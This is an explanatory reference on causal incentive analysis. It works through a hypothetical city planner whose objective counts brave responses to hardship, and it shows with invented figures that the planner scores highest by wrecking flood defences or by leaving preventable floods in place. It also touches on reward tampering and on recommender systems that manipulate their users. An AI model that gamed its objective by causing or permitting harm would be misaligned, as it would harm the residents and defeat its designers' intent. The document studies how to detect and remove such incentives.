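# Causal incentive analysis of objectives that reward responses to hardship

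## What is an objective that rewards responses to hardship, and how can its incentives be drawn?

An objective that rewards responses to hardship gives a system a higher score when people show courage, compassion or resilience in the face of pain, loss, danger or difficulty. Suppose a city has an automated planner spend its welfare budget to maximize the number of residents who respond well to hardship over the coming year. The planner can pay for training and counselling, which help people cope. It can also repair the flood defences or let them decay. A resident adds one to the score by going through a flood bravely, but adds nothing if no flood reaches them. Causal incentive analysis uses a diagram of causes and effects to work out what such a system stands to gain by influencing each part of its surroundings. It can show whether the planner has an incentive to let the defences decay, and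 whether another objective could reward bravery without creating that incentive.

Here, an optimizer is a system that chooses the action or policy with the highest expected score under its objective. Hardship (H) is the pain, loss, danger or difficulty that a person faces. A virtuous response (V) is a courageous, compassionate or resilient reaction to hardship. Support (S) is help or training that makes a virtuous response more likely when hardship occurs.

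### Why the response needs its occasion

Philosophers of religion have also argued about this dependence. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, Mackie (1955) examined the defence that God allows pain because it makes sympathy and heroism possible. He called pain and misery first order evil, and the goods that arise out of them second order goods. According to the defence, the evil is "logically, not merely causally, necessary" to those goods.

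For an optimizer a lot hangs on that phrase. If danger merely caused courage, in the way that a bitter drug causes recovery, a sufficiently capable system might find a sweeter drug. Compassion for someone's suffering has no such substitute, because a world without the suffering does not contain the compassion for it either, and more capability does not change this. (A false alarm can bring out real courage, but the person who hears it still goes through the fear, and fear is a hardship.)

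Mackie also argued that a God whose goodness consists in promoting second order goods is not concerned to minimise first order evil, which he thought some theists might find disturbing. An optimizer that scores only virtuous responses does not aim to minimise first order evil either, because its score omits that evil. Mackie's more serious objection was that pain and danger also make possible second order evils, such as cruelty, callousness and cowardice. The planner's score leaves these out, so a resident who panics and abandons a neighbour adds zero, just like a resident who stayed dry.

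### Response, disposition and relief

Someone who wants a city to value courage might want it to reward brave responses to hardships such as floods, the disposition to respond bravely, or the relief of the hardships themselves. A year without floods would score differently under each of these objectives.

We call both acts and people brave, and Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, asks which use comes first. Aristotle held that an act is virtuous only if it comes from a firm and settled character, while the British philosopher W. D. Ross held that the motive at the time is enough. Hurka sides with Ross. In his most persuasive case, a military committee is considering a medal for a soldier who threw himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and no member would withhold it until they knew whether the act was in character. If he is right, an objective can count virtuous responses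 one at a time without looking into anyone's history. An Aristotelian count would leave out acts that were out of character, so it would be lower. Both count what people do and feel in response to hardship, so both would be zero in a year without any.

Dispositions are different because people keep them even when nothing calls for them. Aristotle granted that a person can possess virtue while asleep, and Ross thought a habitually unselfish state of mind has some value even when the person is not exercising it. An objective that rewards dispositions could therefore give its highest score to a city where everyone is ready for a flood, even if no flood comes. But it is hard to find out who is ready, because the clearest evidence is what people do in a flood.

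Hurka ends by considering the view, held by some psychologists, that whether people act well depends more on small features of the situation than on stable character. If that is right, Hurka says, anyone who wants more generous acts should put people in situations that bring out generosity. This advice is harmless when given to a person with ordinary scruples, but an optimizer that counts brave acts could raise its count by causing floods, since floods are among the situations that bring out bravery.

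Rewarding relief is safe if the score depends on how little hardship remains at the end of the year. It is less safe if the score depends on how much hardship the planner removes, because there has to be some hardship to remove. Mackie listed the gradual decrease of first order evil as a second order good, alongside sympathy and heroism. It belongs there because evil has to exist before it can decrease, just as there has to be some hardship before anyone can respond to it with courage.

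The city's objective rewards responses to hardship. Whether this gives the planner a reason to influence the hardship itself depends on how the planner's choices, the hardship, the support and the responses are connected. A diagram can show these connections.

### Causal influence diagrams

Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems that optimize an objective in a given environment. A causal influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects without forming cycles. A decision node, usually a square, represents what the optimizer chooses, and a utility node, often a diamond, represents the optimizer's score. The remaining nodes, called chance nodes or structure nodes, describe the world.

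Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what information the optimizer has when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system has only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has arrows from physical activity to both fitness and the step count, and a dotted information link from the step count to the decision. No arrow runs from physical activity to the decision, because the system can't observe activity directly and has to use the step count as a proxy.

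The graph shows only which variables influence which, while a structural causal influence model also specifies how. Everitt and colleagues define the model as a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩, where G is the diagram, E contains one chance term for every variable, F contains the structural functions, and P is a probability distribution that makes the chance terms independent of one another. A structural function computes a variable from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own chance term. All the randomness comes from the chance terms. The decision node has no structural function, so the optimizer chooses a policy, which is a rule that picks a decision based on the variables with information links into the decision node. Once the policy and the values of the chance terms are set, the functions compute every other variable. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

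This way of reasoning requires very little knowledge of how the system works inside. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a 2020 paper on the same theory, notes that the analysis holds for any architecture, so long as the agent is capable enough at attaining utility. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) observes that the analysis describes incentives but does not install or remove them. Researchers have used such diagrams to study systems that tamper with their own reward, recommenders that polarize their users, and deception and manipulation by AI; *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) gives a short history. Everitt and colleagues name two limits that matter for the planner. Whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships, and the graph alone cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, which is a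 reason to put numbers on the case.

### The basic graph

For the planner, let D be its decision and U its score. The graph has five arrows:

```
D → H      D → S
H → V      S → V
V → U
```

The planner's decision affects how much hardship occurs, because the planner controls the flood defences. It also affects how much support people have. Hardship and support together determine whether a virtuous response (V) occurs, and the score depends on that response. Two routes therefore lead from the decision to the score, one through hardship and one through support, and they meet at V.

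The missing arrows matter just as much. No arrow runs directly from H to U, so the objective rewards or penalizes hardship only through responses. No arrow runs from S to H, so training does not change a resident's chance of meeting a flood. There are no information links, so the planner chooses without first seeing who is in trouble, and its policy is just a choice of action (or a lottery over actions). An objective that rewarded low hardship would need an arrow from H to U. One that rewarded dispositions would need an additional node for character, with an arrow into U.

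The arrow from V to U is an idealization, because it assumes that the score measures V correctly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, treat the utility function as a core means by which developers incentivise behaviour, and they point out that a training objective cannot depend directly on variables the developers do not observe. Virtue depends on motives, which are hard to observe. Hurka notes that people take back the word "generous" when they learn that the giver only wanted to impress a bystander. A real city could score only the outward signs of courage, so its graph would need a measurement between V and U, and the planner could also influence that measurement. The basic graph's assumption favours the objective, so any problem that remains under it is not caused by measurement.

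### A running example

The following illustration is this reference's own, and its numbers are made up rather than estimated from any real city. There are 100 people. A share h of them meet hardship, and each person who does has a chance q of responding well. The planner has six possible actions.

| Action | Share who meet hardship (h) | Chance of a good response (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 0.10 | 0.5 |
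| Support | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| Prevent | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Prevent and support | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Cause | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Cause and support | 0.40 | 0.7 |

Preventing means strengthening the defences, and causing means wrecking them. Letting hardship continue corresponds to leaving things alone when prevention was available.

The structural functions work like a lottery. Each resident gets two tickets, and the number on each is drawn independently at random from 1 to 100. These numbers are the chance terms. The first determines hardship, with H = 1 if it is at most 100·h and H = 0 otherwise. The second determines the response of a resident who meets hardship, with V = 1 if it is at most 100·q and V = 0 otherwise. V is also 0 for any resident who does not meet hardship. The variable S records whether the action includes support, which determines whether q is 0.7 or 0.5. The score U is the number of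 residents with V = 1.

A resident meets hardship with probability h and then responds well with probability q. The tickets are independent, so the two probabilities multiply, and over 100 residents the expected number of good responses is

100 · h · q.

The formula rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that residents who suffer hardship are no better or worse at coping than the rest. If the poorest streets flooded first and their residents also had the fewest resources for coping, poverty would affect both hardship and response, and the model would need a node for it. The second is that q does not fall as h rises, although in a real disaster 40 people in trouble might exhaust helpers who could manage 10.

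### Interventions

To find how hardship affects the score, we replace the rule that normally determines H with a fixed value h₀ (0 or 1 when the variable describes a single resident). This is an intervention, written do(H = h₀). We keep every other rule and every ticket the same, then recompute the model, which may change variables downstream of H but not those upstream. The value that V then takes is its potential response, written with the intervention as a subscript.

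In this model, the logical necessity Mackie describes is a property of the function that determines V. If an intervention sets hardship to zero, written do(H = 0), then V is 0 for every resident, regardless of the tickets or the quality of the support.

Setting a variable is different from observing its value, and confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic with two treatments and patients whose rescaled ages run evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to everyone at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4. On treatment 1 the cut-off is lower, say 0.3. In the clinic's records nobody on treatment 0 recovers, since all of those patients are old, while 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 do. Treatment 0 is nevertheless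 better overall, because 40% of patients would recover if everyone received it, against 30% if everyone received treatment 1. An optimizer's incentives depend on what its actions bring about, so the analysis has to use interventions rather than correlations, such as one between past floods and past bravery.

### Nested counterfactuals

A single action by the planner can change both hardship and support. To isolate an action's effect through hardship alone, we have to combine two hypothetical worlds. We work out what hardship would have been under one action, set hardship to that value in a world where the planner takes a different action, and see what follows.

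Suppose a resident has a hardship ticket of 25 and a response ticket of 60. Under "support", the flood reaches only residents with hardship tickets up to 10, so this resident stays dry and V = 0. Under "cause", it reaches those with hardship tickets up to 40, including this resident, but without support only response tickets up to 50 succeed, so again V = 0. If everything stays as it is under "support" except that the resident faces the hardship "cause" would have produced, the flood arrives and the resident has had the training. Response tickets up to 70 then succeed, so V = 1. This resident responds well only when the hardship from "cause" is combined with the training from "support".

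If d stands for "cause", then H_d is the hardship that would have occurred under d, and U_{H_d} is the score when hardship takes that value and everything else follows the policy actually in force. U_{H_d} is called a nested counterfactual because the value used in one hypothetical is the result of another. In this example, the single action "cause and support" reproduces the mixed world, but the definition does not require such an action to exist. Everitt and colleagues introduce the notation with a recommender system whose posts affect a user's clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. If O is the user's opinions and d is a post other than the default, U_{O_d} is the clicks on the default post by a user with the opinions d would have produced, so d affects clicks only through opinions.

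Roughly, an optimizer has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its score depends on how its decision affects that variable. Their definition tests for this by comparing U_{X_d} with the ordinary score. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the same device to construct objectives that count only the effects along chosen paths.

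## When does an optimizer gain by causing hardship?

The city's objective is a raw count of the residents who respond well, so each action has an expected score of 100 · h · q.

| Action | h | q | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 0.10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Support | 0.10 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Prevent | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prevent and support | 0.02 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Cause | 0.40 | 0.5 | 20 |
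| Cause and support | 0.40 | 0.7 | 28 |

The planner scores highest by wrecking the flood defences and training the residents. This scores four times as much as training alone and twenty times as much as training combined with prevention. The objective has no term for floods, and the planner would choose this option without any wish to hurt anyone, because it has the largest number in the last column.

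"Cause and support" changes hardship and support together, so we cannot tell from the total of 28 how much each contributes. The definition of an instrumental control incentive lets us separate their contributions.

### The definition

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues consider a model with a single decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, in the decision context pa^D, if for all optimal policies π*

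E_π*[ U_{X_d} | pa^D ] ≠ E_π*[ U | pa^D ].

- π* is an optimal policy, and E_π* is the average over the chance terms when the optimizer follows it.
- pa^D is what the optimizer has observed when it decides, and the bar means "given". The planner observes nothing, so for the planner this part drops out.
- U is the score, or the sum of the scores if the diagram has several utility nodes.
- U_{X_d} is the nested counterfactual: the score when X takes the value X_d that it would have had under a comparison decision d, while everything else follows π*.

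The formula does not specify which decisions d may stand for. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) requires that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for at least one alternative decision d in at least one context that occurs with positive probability.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the test in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the optimizer has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy affects the score, there is an incentive on X. Judea Pearl, whose causal models the theory builds on, calls this a natural indirect effect of the decision on the score.

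### How much of the score travels through hardship

The planner has one optimal policy, "cause and support". For the comparison, let d be "leave things alone". The residents then get the training that comes with the optimal policy but only the hardship that inaction would have produced, and the expected score is 100 · 0.10 · 0.7 = 7. The actual expected score is 28, so 21 points come from the planner's effect on hardship, and the planner has an instrumental control incentive on hardship.

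The 21 points come from residents with hardship tickets from 11 to 40, who are in trouble only because the planner wrecked the defences. There are 30 of them on average, and 70% respond well.

The same test works for support. If we keep the floods but return the training to its level under inaction, the score is 100 · 0.40 · 0.5 = 20, so 8 points come through support. The two amounts add up to 29, although the best action beats inaction by only 23. The extra 6 points are counted twice because, of the 30 residents whom the planner put in trouble, a fifth respond well only because of the training, and we lose those 6 responses whether we remove the flood or the training. The 21 points are therefore what the planner would lose if hardship alone returned to its level under inaction, not a share of a fixed total.

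Hardship and support also make each other more valuable to the planner. Each additional resident in trouble adds 0.5 points on average without training and 0.7 with it. Training adds 2 points when 10 residents are in trouble and 8 points when 40 are. A city that improves its counselling to help residents therefore also increases the number of points the planner gains from a flood.

The city wants the planner to have an incentive on support, since without it the planner would gain nothing by training anybody. The planner also has an incentive on the virtuous response, because it can raise its score only by raising the number of responses. If a designer removed every control incentive, the planner would gain nothing by doing anything, so the aim has to be to remove only the incentive on hardship.

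Everitt, Fox and colleagues also mention a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who ask whether the agent would act differently if its decision did not influence the variable. If hardship stayed at 10% whatever the planner did, all three actions that include training would score 7, and the planner would have no reason to prefer the one that wrecks the defences.

### Leaving hardship in place

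Suppose the city makes it impossible for the planner to damage the defences. Both "cause" actions disappear, and the best remaining action is "support", with a score of 7. The planner still won't repair the defences, even if the repairs are free, because prevention would lower the score from 5 to 1 without training, or from 7 to 1.4 with it. Prevention spares an average of 8 residents from hardship, and each would have added 0.5 points to the score without training, or 0.7 with it.

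This incentive is easy to miss if we compare the planner's behaviour only with inaction. Hardship is the same under "support" as under "leave things alone", so when d is "leave things alone", both sides of the definition equal 7. When d is "prevent", hardship falls to 2% and the score falls to 1.4, so 5.6 points depend on hardship that the planner could have prevented. A ban on causing harm does not remove this incentive, because the planner gains those points by failing to prevent hardship.

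The example ignores crowding. If 40 people in trouble overwhelmed the helpers, the chance of a good response would fall. If it fell below 0.175, "cause and support" would score less than the 7 points for support alone. Crowding could therefore remove the planner's reason to cause floods, but it could not make prevention worthwhile. Even if both residents still in trouble after prevention responded perfectly, the score would be 2, which is less than the 5 points for doing nothing. More generally, the raw count is zero when there is no hardship, so an action that eliminates hardship can't be optimal if another available action leads to any good responses.

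### Finding the incentive on the graph

We found these incentives with numbers, but a designer will often have only the graph. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph "admits" an instrumental control incentive on X if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. They prove that this is so exactly when a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forward) runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

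D ⇢ X ⇢ U.

The dashed arrows can stand for several steps. In the planner's graph, the path is D → H → V → U, so the graph admits the incentive on hardship. It also admits one on support, through D → S → V → U.

The first half of the proof shows that there is no incentive without a path. If the path is missing, either the decision cannot reach X or X cannot reach the utility.

If the decision cannot reach X, then for any fixed values of the chance terms, X is the same under every decision, so replacing X by X_d leaves the score unchanged. If X cannot reach the utility, X_d may differ from X, but the score is the same for every value of X. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal for every policy and every model with that graph. A missing path therefore guarantees this equality, provided that the graph is right.

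The other half shows that whenever there is a path, some model with that graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues construct one in which the decision can be 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which scores 1. If we set X to the value it would have had under the decision 0, then X is 0, the rest of the path copies it, and the score is 0. The scores differ, so this model has the incentive.

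For the planner's graph, this construction describes a town where one switch floods everyone or no one, and everyone who is flooded responds well. The example is crude, but the proof needs only one, so nobody can improve on the criterion using the graph alone. If there is a path, ruling out the incentive requires knowing something about the functions. For instance, if a city's sea walls were too solid for the planner to damage or improve, the functions would give the same h for every action, and there would be no incentive on hardship even though the graph had an arrow from D to H.

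The criterion helps check proposed repairs, because a repair that leaves the path in place has not ruled out the incentive. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider systems that learn from human feedback. The system's behaviour can affect a person's preferences, which affect the feedback, so there is a path through the preferences. One proposed remedy is a helper system that advises the person on what feedback to give. This may make manipulation harder, but the preferences are still on the path, so the incentive remains. For the same reason, hiring better judges of courage would not solve the city's problem. A penalty on hardship would add an arrow from H to U but leave the path through V in place.

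*MONA* (2025) uses the theorem to compare two ways of training an agent that acts over many steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximize its reward over time, has a control incentive on every later state and reward when it takes an action. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on the current step's state and rewards.

### Value of control and response incentives

Other concepts in the same theory are easy to confuse with a control incentive. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. That decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so there is a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would like to control it but can't, so there is no control incentive on illness. The lecturer can't control the number of graduate students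 in the class either, but knows it beforehand and can take it into account.

A variable has positive value of control if the optimizer could score more by choosing the rule that determines it. Everitt and colleagues write this as

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g^X} E_π[U_{g^X}],

where g^X is a new rule for X in place of the old one. Whether the optimizer has any means of changing the rule does not matter. A chess program, Carey and colleagues point out, would always value control over its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. They introduced control incentives because the older concept overstated what shapes an agent's decisions.

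Suppose a national agency owns the flood defences and the planner can pay only for training. There is no longer an arrow from D to H, so 10% of residents meet hardship whatever the planner does, and its best score is 7. If it could set the rule for hardship, it would put every resident in hardship and score 70. Control over hardship is therefore worth 63 points to this planner, although it has no control incentive on hardship and does no harm. The danger is that someone later puts the defences under its management, which would create the incentive without any change to the objective.

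Value of control can also be zero when the control incentive is large. A planner that could already flood every street, and did, would score 70 and gain nothing from further control over hardship. Yet 63 of its points would depend on the hardship it caused, because the score would drop to 7 if hardship went back to 10%. So we need the control incentive to know what an optimizer may do with the powers it has. Value of control is more useful for deciding which powers to withhold.

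A response incentive runs in the opposite direction, from the world to the decision. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X changes the decision for some values of the chance terms. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. The basic graph has no response incentives because no arrows lead into D. No arrow can run from hardship to D, because the decision already influences hardship and the arrow would create a cycle. The planner can respond only to something that comes before the decision, such as a storm.

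Suppose the national agency still controls the defences, and a storm will strike either the north or the south of the city, with equal probability, and put 10 residents there in trouble. The planner has enough trainers for one district. If it has to guess, it scores 7 half the time and 5 half the time, so 6 on average. If it can see from a weather report where the storm is going, it sends the trainers there and scores 7. There is still no control incentive on hardship, but there is a response incentive on the storm, because an intervention that moved the storm would change the report and therefore the decision.

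Most people would want a welfare planner to behave like this. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that responds to its shutdown button, which is also desirable, but they note that it would be concerning if a hiring or admissions system responded to an applicant's race. A system can also respond badly. Even if the planner could also use the report to send pumps that keep water out of people's homes, it would still send the trainers if it were maximizing the raw count. A compassionate official's decision would depend on the storm too, but the official would send the pumps.

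### What the criterion leaves open

The graph does not show whether the optimizer gains by raising or lowering hardship. Suppose the city instead counts every resident except those who meet hardship and respond badly. The expected score becomes 100 · (1 − h · (1 − q)). If V now stands for being in the counted group, the graph has the same five arrows and admits the same incentive on hardship. But the best action is now "prevent and support", which scores 99.4, while "cause and support" scores 88. If we keep the training and set hardship to its level under inaction, the score falls from 99.4 to 97. This planner therefore has a control incentive on hardship, and it lowers hardship by repairing the defences. With the raw count, the planner gains from more hardship because V is zero whenever H is zero. The arrows do not show this because it is a property of the function for V.

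The definition of a control incentive requires only that the two sides differ. Suppose training came only in a package with small repairs that reduced hardship from 10% to 8%. The package would score 5.6, and the planner would choose it over inaction, which scores 5. Setting hardship back to 10% would raise the score to 7. So there is a control incentive on hardship, even though the optimal action lowers hardship and loses 1.4 points by doing so. To find out whether the optimizer gains through a variable, we have to compute both sides and see which is larger.

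A wrong graph can lead an analyst to miss an incentive to cause hardship. Suppose the same crews maintain the flood walls and run the training courses, but the analyst does not know this. The analyst's graph has no arrow from D to H, so the criterion rules out an incentive on hardship, even though the planner can cause more floods by keeping the crews in the classroom. Observing outcomes under different policies may not expose the mistake. Everitt and colleagues show two diagrams that give identical probabilities for every policy, although only one contains the arrow from X to the utility, and only that one gets the incentive right. Arrows that the designers put there, such as the one from V to U, are easier to be sure of than the arrow from D to H, which depends on how the city works.

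The test also leaves out side effects, which are changes in hardship that don't improve the score. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the separate term "impact incentive" for a tendency to influence a variable whether or not doing so improves the score.

The definition is about optimal policies, and a trained system may fall short of one. Carey and colleagues claim only that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly. *Incentives from a causal perspective* lists other influences on behaviour, including the learning algorithm and limits on computation. A planner trained on years when nobody touched the defences might never discover that wrecking them raises its score, and might get 7 points when 28 were available. Carey's thesis is theoretical and reports no experiments on AI systems, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear whether current content recommenders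 manipulate their users. The 21-point gain is a good reason to expect trouble from a capable planner, but it is not evidence that any existing system behaves this way.

Finally, the theorem covers one decision by one optimizer. We can treat a plan for several years as a single decision about which policy to follow, but then we can't tell which year's choice carries the incentive. When several learning systems adapt to one another, an optimizer can act as if it had an incentive even when the path is missing. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a common training set-up in which an "actor" chooses actions to get high marks from a "critic", while the critic learns to predict the reward that follows. The actor's utility is the critic's mark, and no path leads to it through the state of the world. But the actor still behaves as if it were trying to control that state, because the critic has learned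 which actions lead to reward. If the city scored its planner with a critic that had learned to predict brave responses, the planner could come to favour floods in the same way.

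## Can a penalty on hardship, or a success rate instead of a count, remove the incentive?

Under the raw count, a resident who meets hardship can add a point to the score but can never take one away. The city could correct this by charging for hardship. Suppose it subtracts c points for every resident who meets hardship, however they respond, and still adds one point for every good response. Each hardship is then worth q − c on average, so the expected score is

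100 · h · (q − c).

| Action | h | q | Score at c = 0.6 | Score at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 0.10 | 0.5 | −1 | −3 |
| Support | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1 | −1 |
| Prevent | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Prevent and support | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Cause | 0.40 | 0.5 | −4 | −12 |
| Cause and support | 0.40 | 0.7 | 4 | −4 |

With a penalty of 0.6 per hardship, "cause and support" is still the best action, with a score of 4. With a penalty of 0.8, it scores −4 and the best action is "prevent and support", which scores −0.2. The planner only compares actions, so it still chooses this one despite the negative score. The best action changes at a penalty of 0.7, the highest chance of a good response that the planner can reach. Above 0.7, each hardship among trained residents lowers the score, while below it each one adds to the score, so the planner gains from having as many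 as possible.

### How training can defeat the penalty

A planner that faces a penalty of 0.6 per hardship and has no trainers loses 0.1 points for each hardship, so it repairs the defences. If the city then hires trainers, the planner gains 0.1 points for each hardship among trained residents, so it wrecks the defences instead. The same can happen with a penalty of 0.8. If a better course raised q to 0.85, "cause and support" would score 2 and "prevent and support" only 0.1. A penalty that was high enough when the city set it can therefore become too low because the city got better at helping people. If hardship itself improved people's character, q would rise along with h, and the penalty would have to be higher still.

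A penalty above the average chance of a good response can also fail to remove the incentive if the planner can choose whom to flood. Suppose trained residents respond well 70% of the time on average, but some do so 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.8 points per flooded resident, a flood that reached only the 90% group would earn a net 0.1 points per resident on average.

No training can raise q above 1, so a penalty of more than 1 per hardship avoids these problems, provided that each hardship leads to at most one good response. The alternative score that counted every resident except those who meet hardship and respond badly equals 100 + 100 · h · (q − 1), which is the score with a penalty of exactly 1 per hardship, plus a constant. With that penalty, a planner with perfect training would be indifferent to floods, and with any larger penalty it would score higher with fewer floods.

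Even a high penalty does not remove the control incentive on hardship. At a penalty of 0.8, the planner's optimal action scores −0.2. If we keep the training but return hardship to its level under inaction, the score is −1, so 0.8 points depend on the planner's effect on hardship. The planner's action still affects the score through hardship, but the planner now gains by lowering hardship instead of raising it. Only at a penalty of 0.7 does a hardship among trained residents leave the expected score unchanged. No city could keep its penalty at that point, because q would differ from resident to resident and change with every new course.

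A welfare planner should have an incentive to reduce hardships such as floods. But people take on some hardships willingly, such as a hard degree or the care of a dying parent, and a planner penalized for each hardship would gain by keeping people away from these too. This incentive grows with the penalty. At a penalty of 2 per hardship, 10.4 points depend on the planner's effect on hardship and only 0.4 on its training, so an objective meant to reward courage would mostly reward reducing the occasions for it. If the city could afford either prevention or training but not both, the planner would choose prevention at any penalty above 0.75.

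So the city can't just pick an enormous penalty. It needs a reason for the size it chooses, and the natural place to look is what philosophers have written about how bad an evil is compared with how good it is to respond well to it.

### Moore's mixed goods

In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, the British philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) discussed "mixed goods", which are good on the whole although something evil or ugly is an essential part of them. He defined a thing's value "on the whole" as the value that comes from combining its parts, plus the value, good or bad, that the parts have by themselves. This is the relevant total for an optimizer that adds up scores, because the badness of a flood still counts when someone meets it bravely.

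Moore thought that courage and compassion both involve awareness of something evil and a kind of hatred of it. To show that the awareness is essential, he asked what we would think of someone who pitied another person's worthy happiness, or who showed defiant contempt for something beautiful. We would not admire either attitude, although it would contain the same feeling.

Moore pointed out that awareness of an evil does not require the evil to exist, so this is not an argument for keeping some evil in the world. An audience can respond properly to the sufferings of King Lear, which are imaginary. If Lear really suffered, Moore held, his suffering would take away more value than the proper feeling towards it could add. He granted that compassion for real suffering is better, as a whole, than compassion for imagined suffering, but he thought the total is bad once we include the suffering itself.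 He also thought that falsely believing in the evil makes a worse mixed good than treating it as fiction. On this view, a city that fooled its residents with a false flood warning would do worse than one that put on *King Lear*.

Moore drew two practical conclusions that bear on the price. When the evil is real, the total is never good on the whole, however fitting the response. But when an evil "already unavoidably exists", it is better that someone should pity or endure it than that it should exist alone. With one point for a good response and a charge of c for the hardship, these conclusions give an order:

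- no hardship: 0
- hardship and a good response: 1 − c
- hardship and no good response: −c

The second line is below the first only if c is greater than 1. Moore's view therefore supports a penalty that no improvement in training can outweigh. It also shows the flaw in the raw count, which treats every hardship as if it already existed and was unavoidable, including hardship that the planner caused or could have prevented.

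Moore briefly addressed the theological defence that Mackie examined. He accepted that an evil might in principle be necessary to the greatest good, "analytically" rather than as a means, but he saw no reason to think that any actual evil is. His claim that the evil is always worse than the response is good rests on his judgement of cases, and he gave no measure of how much worse it is. The chapter therefore has no argument that would persuade someone who thinks a heroic rescue redeems a minor flood.

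### Hurka's comparative principle

Hurka has developed Moore's approach into a more general account of virtue. *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka 2010) starts with things that are good or evil independently of virtue, such as the goods of pleasure and knowledge and the evils of pain and false belief. On this account, loving a good thing or hating an evil thing for itself is good, while hating a good thing or loving an evil thing for itself is evil. Benevolence is therefore good because it is directed at another person's pleasure, and malice is evil because it welcomes another person's pain.

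Hurka's account is recursive, meaning its rules apply again to their own results. *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account* (Hiller, 2012) presents it as two base clauses (pleasure is good, pain is evil) and four recursive clauses, for loving good, loving evil, hating good and hating evil. For example, if my compassion for your pain is good, someone who is glad of my compassion loves something good, and their gladness is a further good.

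Hurka holds that compassion consists in wanting another person's pain to end and being pained when it doesn't. The raw count therefore seems an odd way to honour compassion, because it leads the planner to flood the streets to produce residents who want the flooding to stop.

Hurka's *Value Theory* adds a limit, often called the comparative principle, on how good such attitudes can be. The value of a virtuous attitude is always smaller in magnitude than the value of its object. Compassion for a pain is good, but less good than the pain is evil, so having both can't be better than having neither. Likewise, feeling ashamed of a vicious impulse is good, but it would be better never to have had the impulse.

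If a response is worth a fraction k of the badness of the hardship it responds to, then one hardship is as bad as 1/k responses are good, so the penalty per hardship, measured in responses, is 1/k. The principle requires k to be less than 1, so the penalty has to be greater than 1, as it was for Moore. Hurka at one point supposes that an attitude might have as much as half the value of its object. The penalty would then be 2, and the planner's best action would be "prevent and support", with a score of −2.6, while "cause and support" would score −52.

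The principle still allows virtue to have substantial value. With a ratio of one half, pursuing ten units of pleasure for somebody else is worth five units, more than one unit of one's own pleasure. But the principle excludes the view, which Hurka attributes to Ross among others, that virtue is infinitely more valuable than pleasure. On that view, no finite penalty on hardship would be enough, since the smallest gain in courage would justify a flood of any size. Hurka finds the view hard to accept because it implies that the life of a virtuous person in unremitting agony is overwhelmingly good.

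### Objections to the principle

The blog post *simpler view* (2008) raises a difficulty for the comparative principle. When someone spends hours looking for a present because they think a friend will love it, the principle implies that their care is worth less than the pleasure the present gives. This seems to leave out much of what we value in presents. The post proposes listing virtue among the base goods instead. That would solve the problem about presents, but the planner would lose the upper limit on the value of compassion. If that value did not depend on the badness of the pain, nothing in the theory would stop it from exceeding that badness, and the case for a penalty above 1 would need some other support.

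Philosophers who follow Aristotle object that Hurka values attitudes rather than traits of character. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, note that most of the theorists they review treat a virtue as a trait. Honesty, for example, includes noticing when honesty is at issue and seeing what it requires, and neither of these is an attitude to a particular good or evil. A trait has no single object, so it is unclear which object's value its own value would have to be less than. Copp and Sobel allow that Hurka's theory might still explain part of a trait's value, since traits include dispositions to have good attitudes. The Aristotelian objection matters most to a city that rewards dispositions, because individual responses are much closer to Hurka's attitudes.

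*Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends the Aristotelian position more directly. It argues, against Hurka, that the value of virtue differs in kind from the goodness that consequentialists find in states of affairs, and is in some sense greater. If so, there may be no rate at which courage offsets floods, and so no correct penalty for the city to find. The city would also have to ask whether a total score could represent the value of courage.

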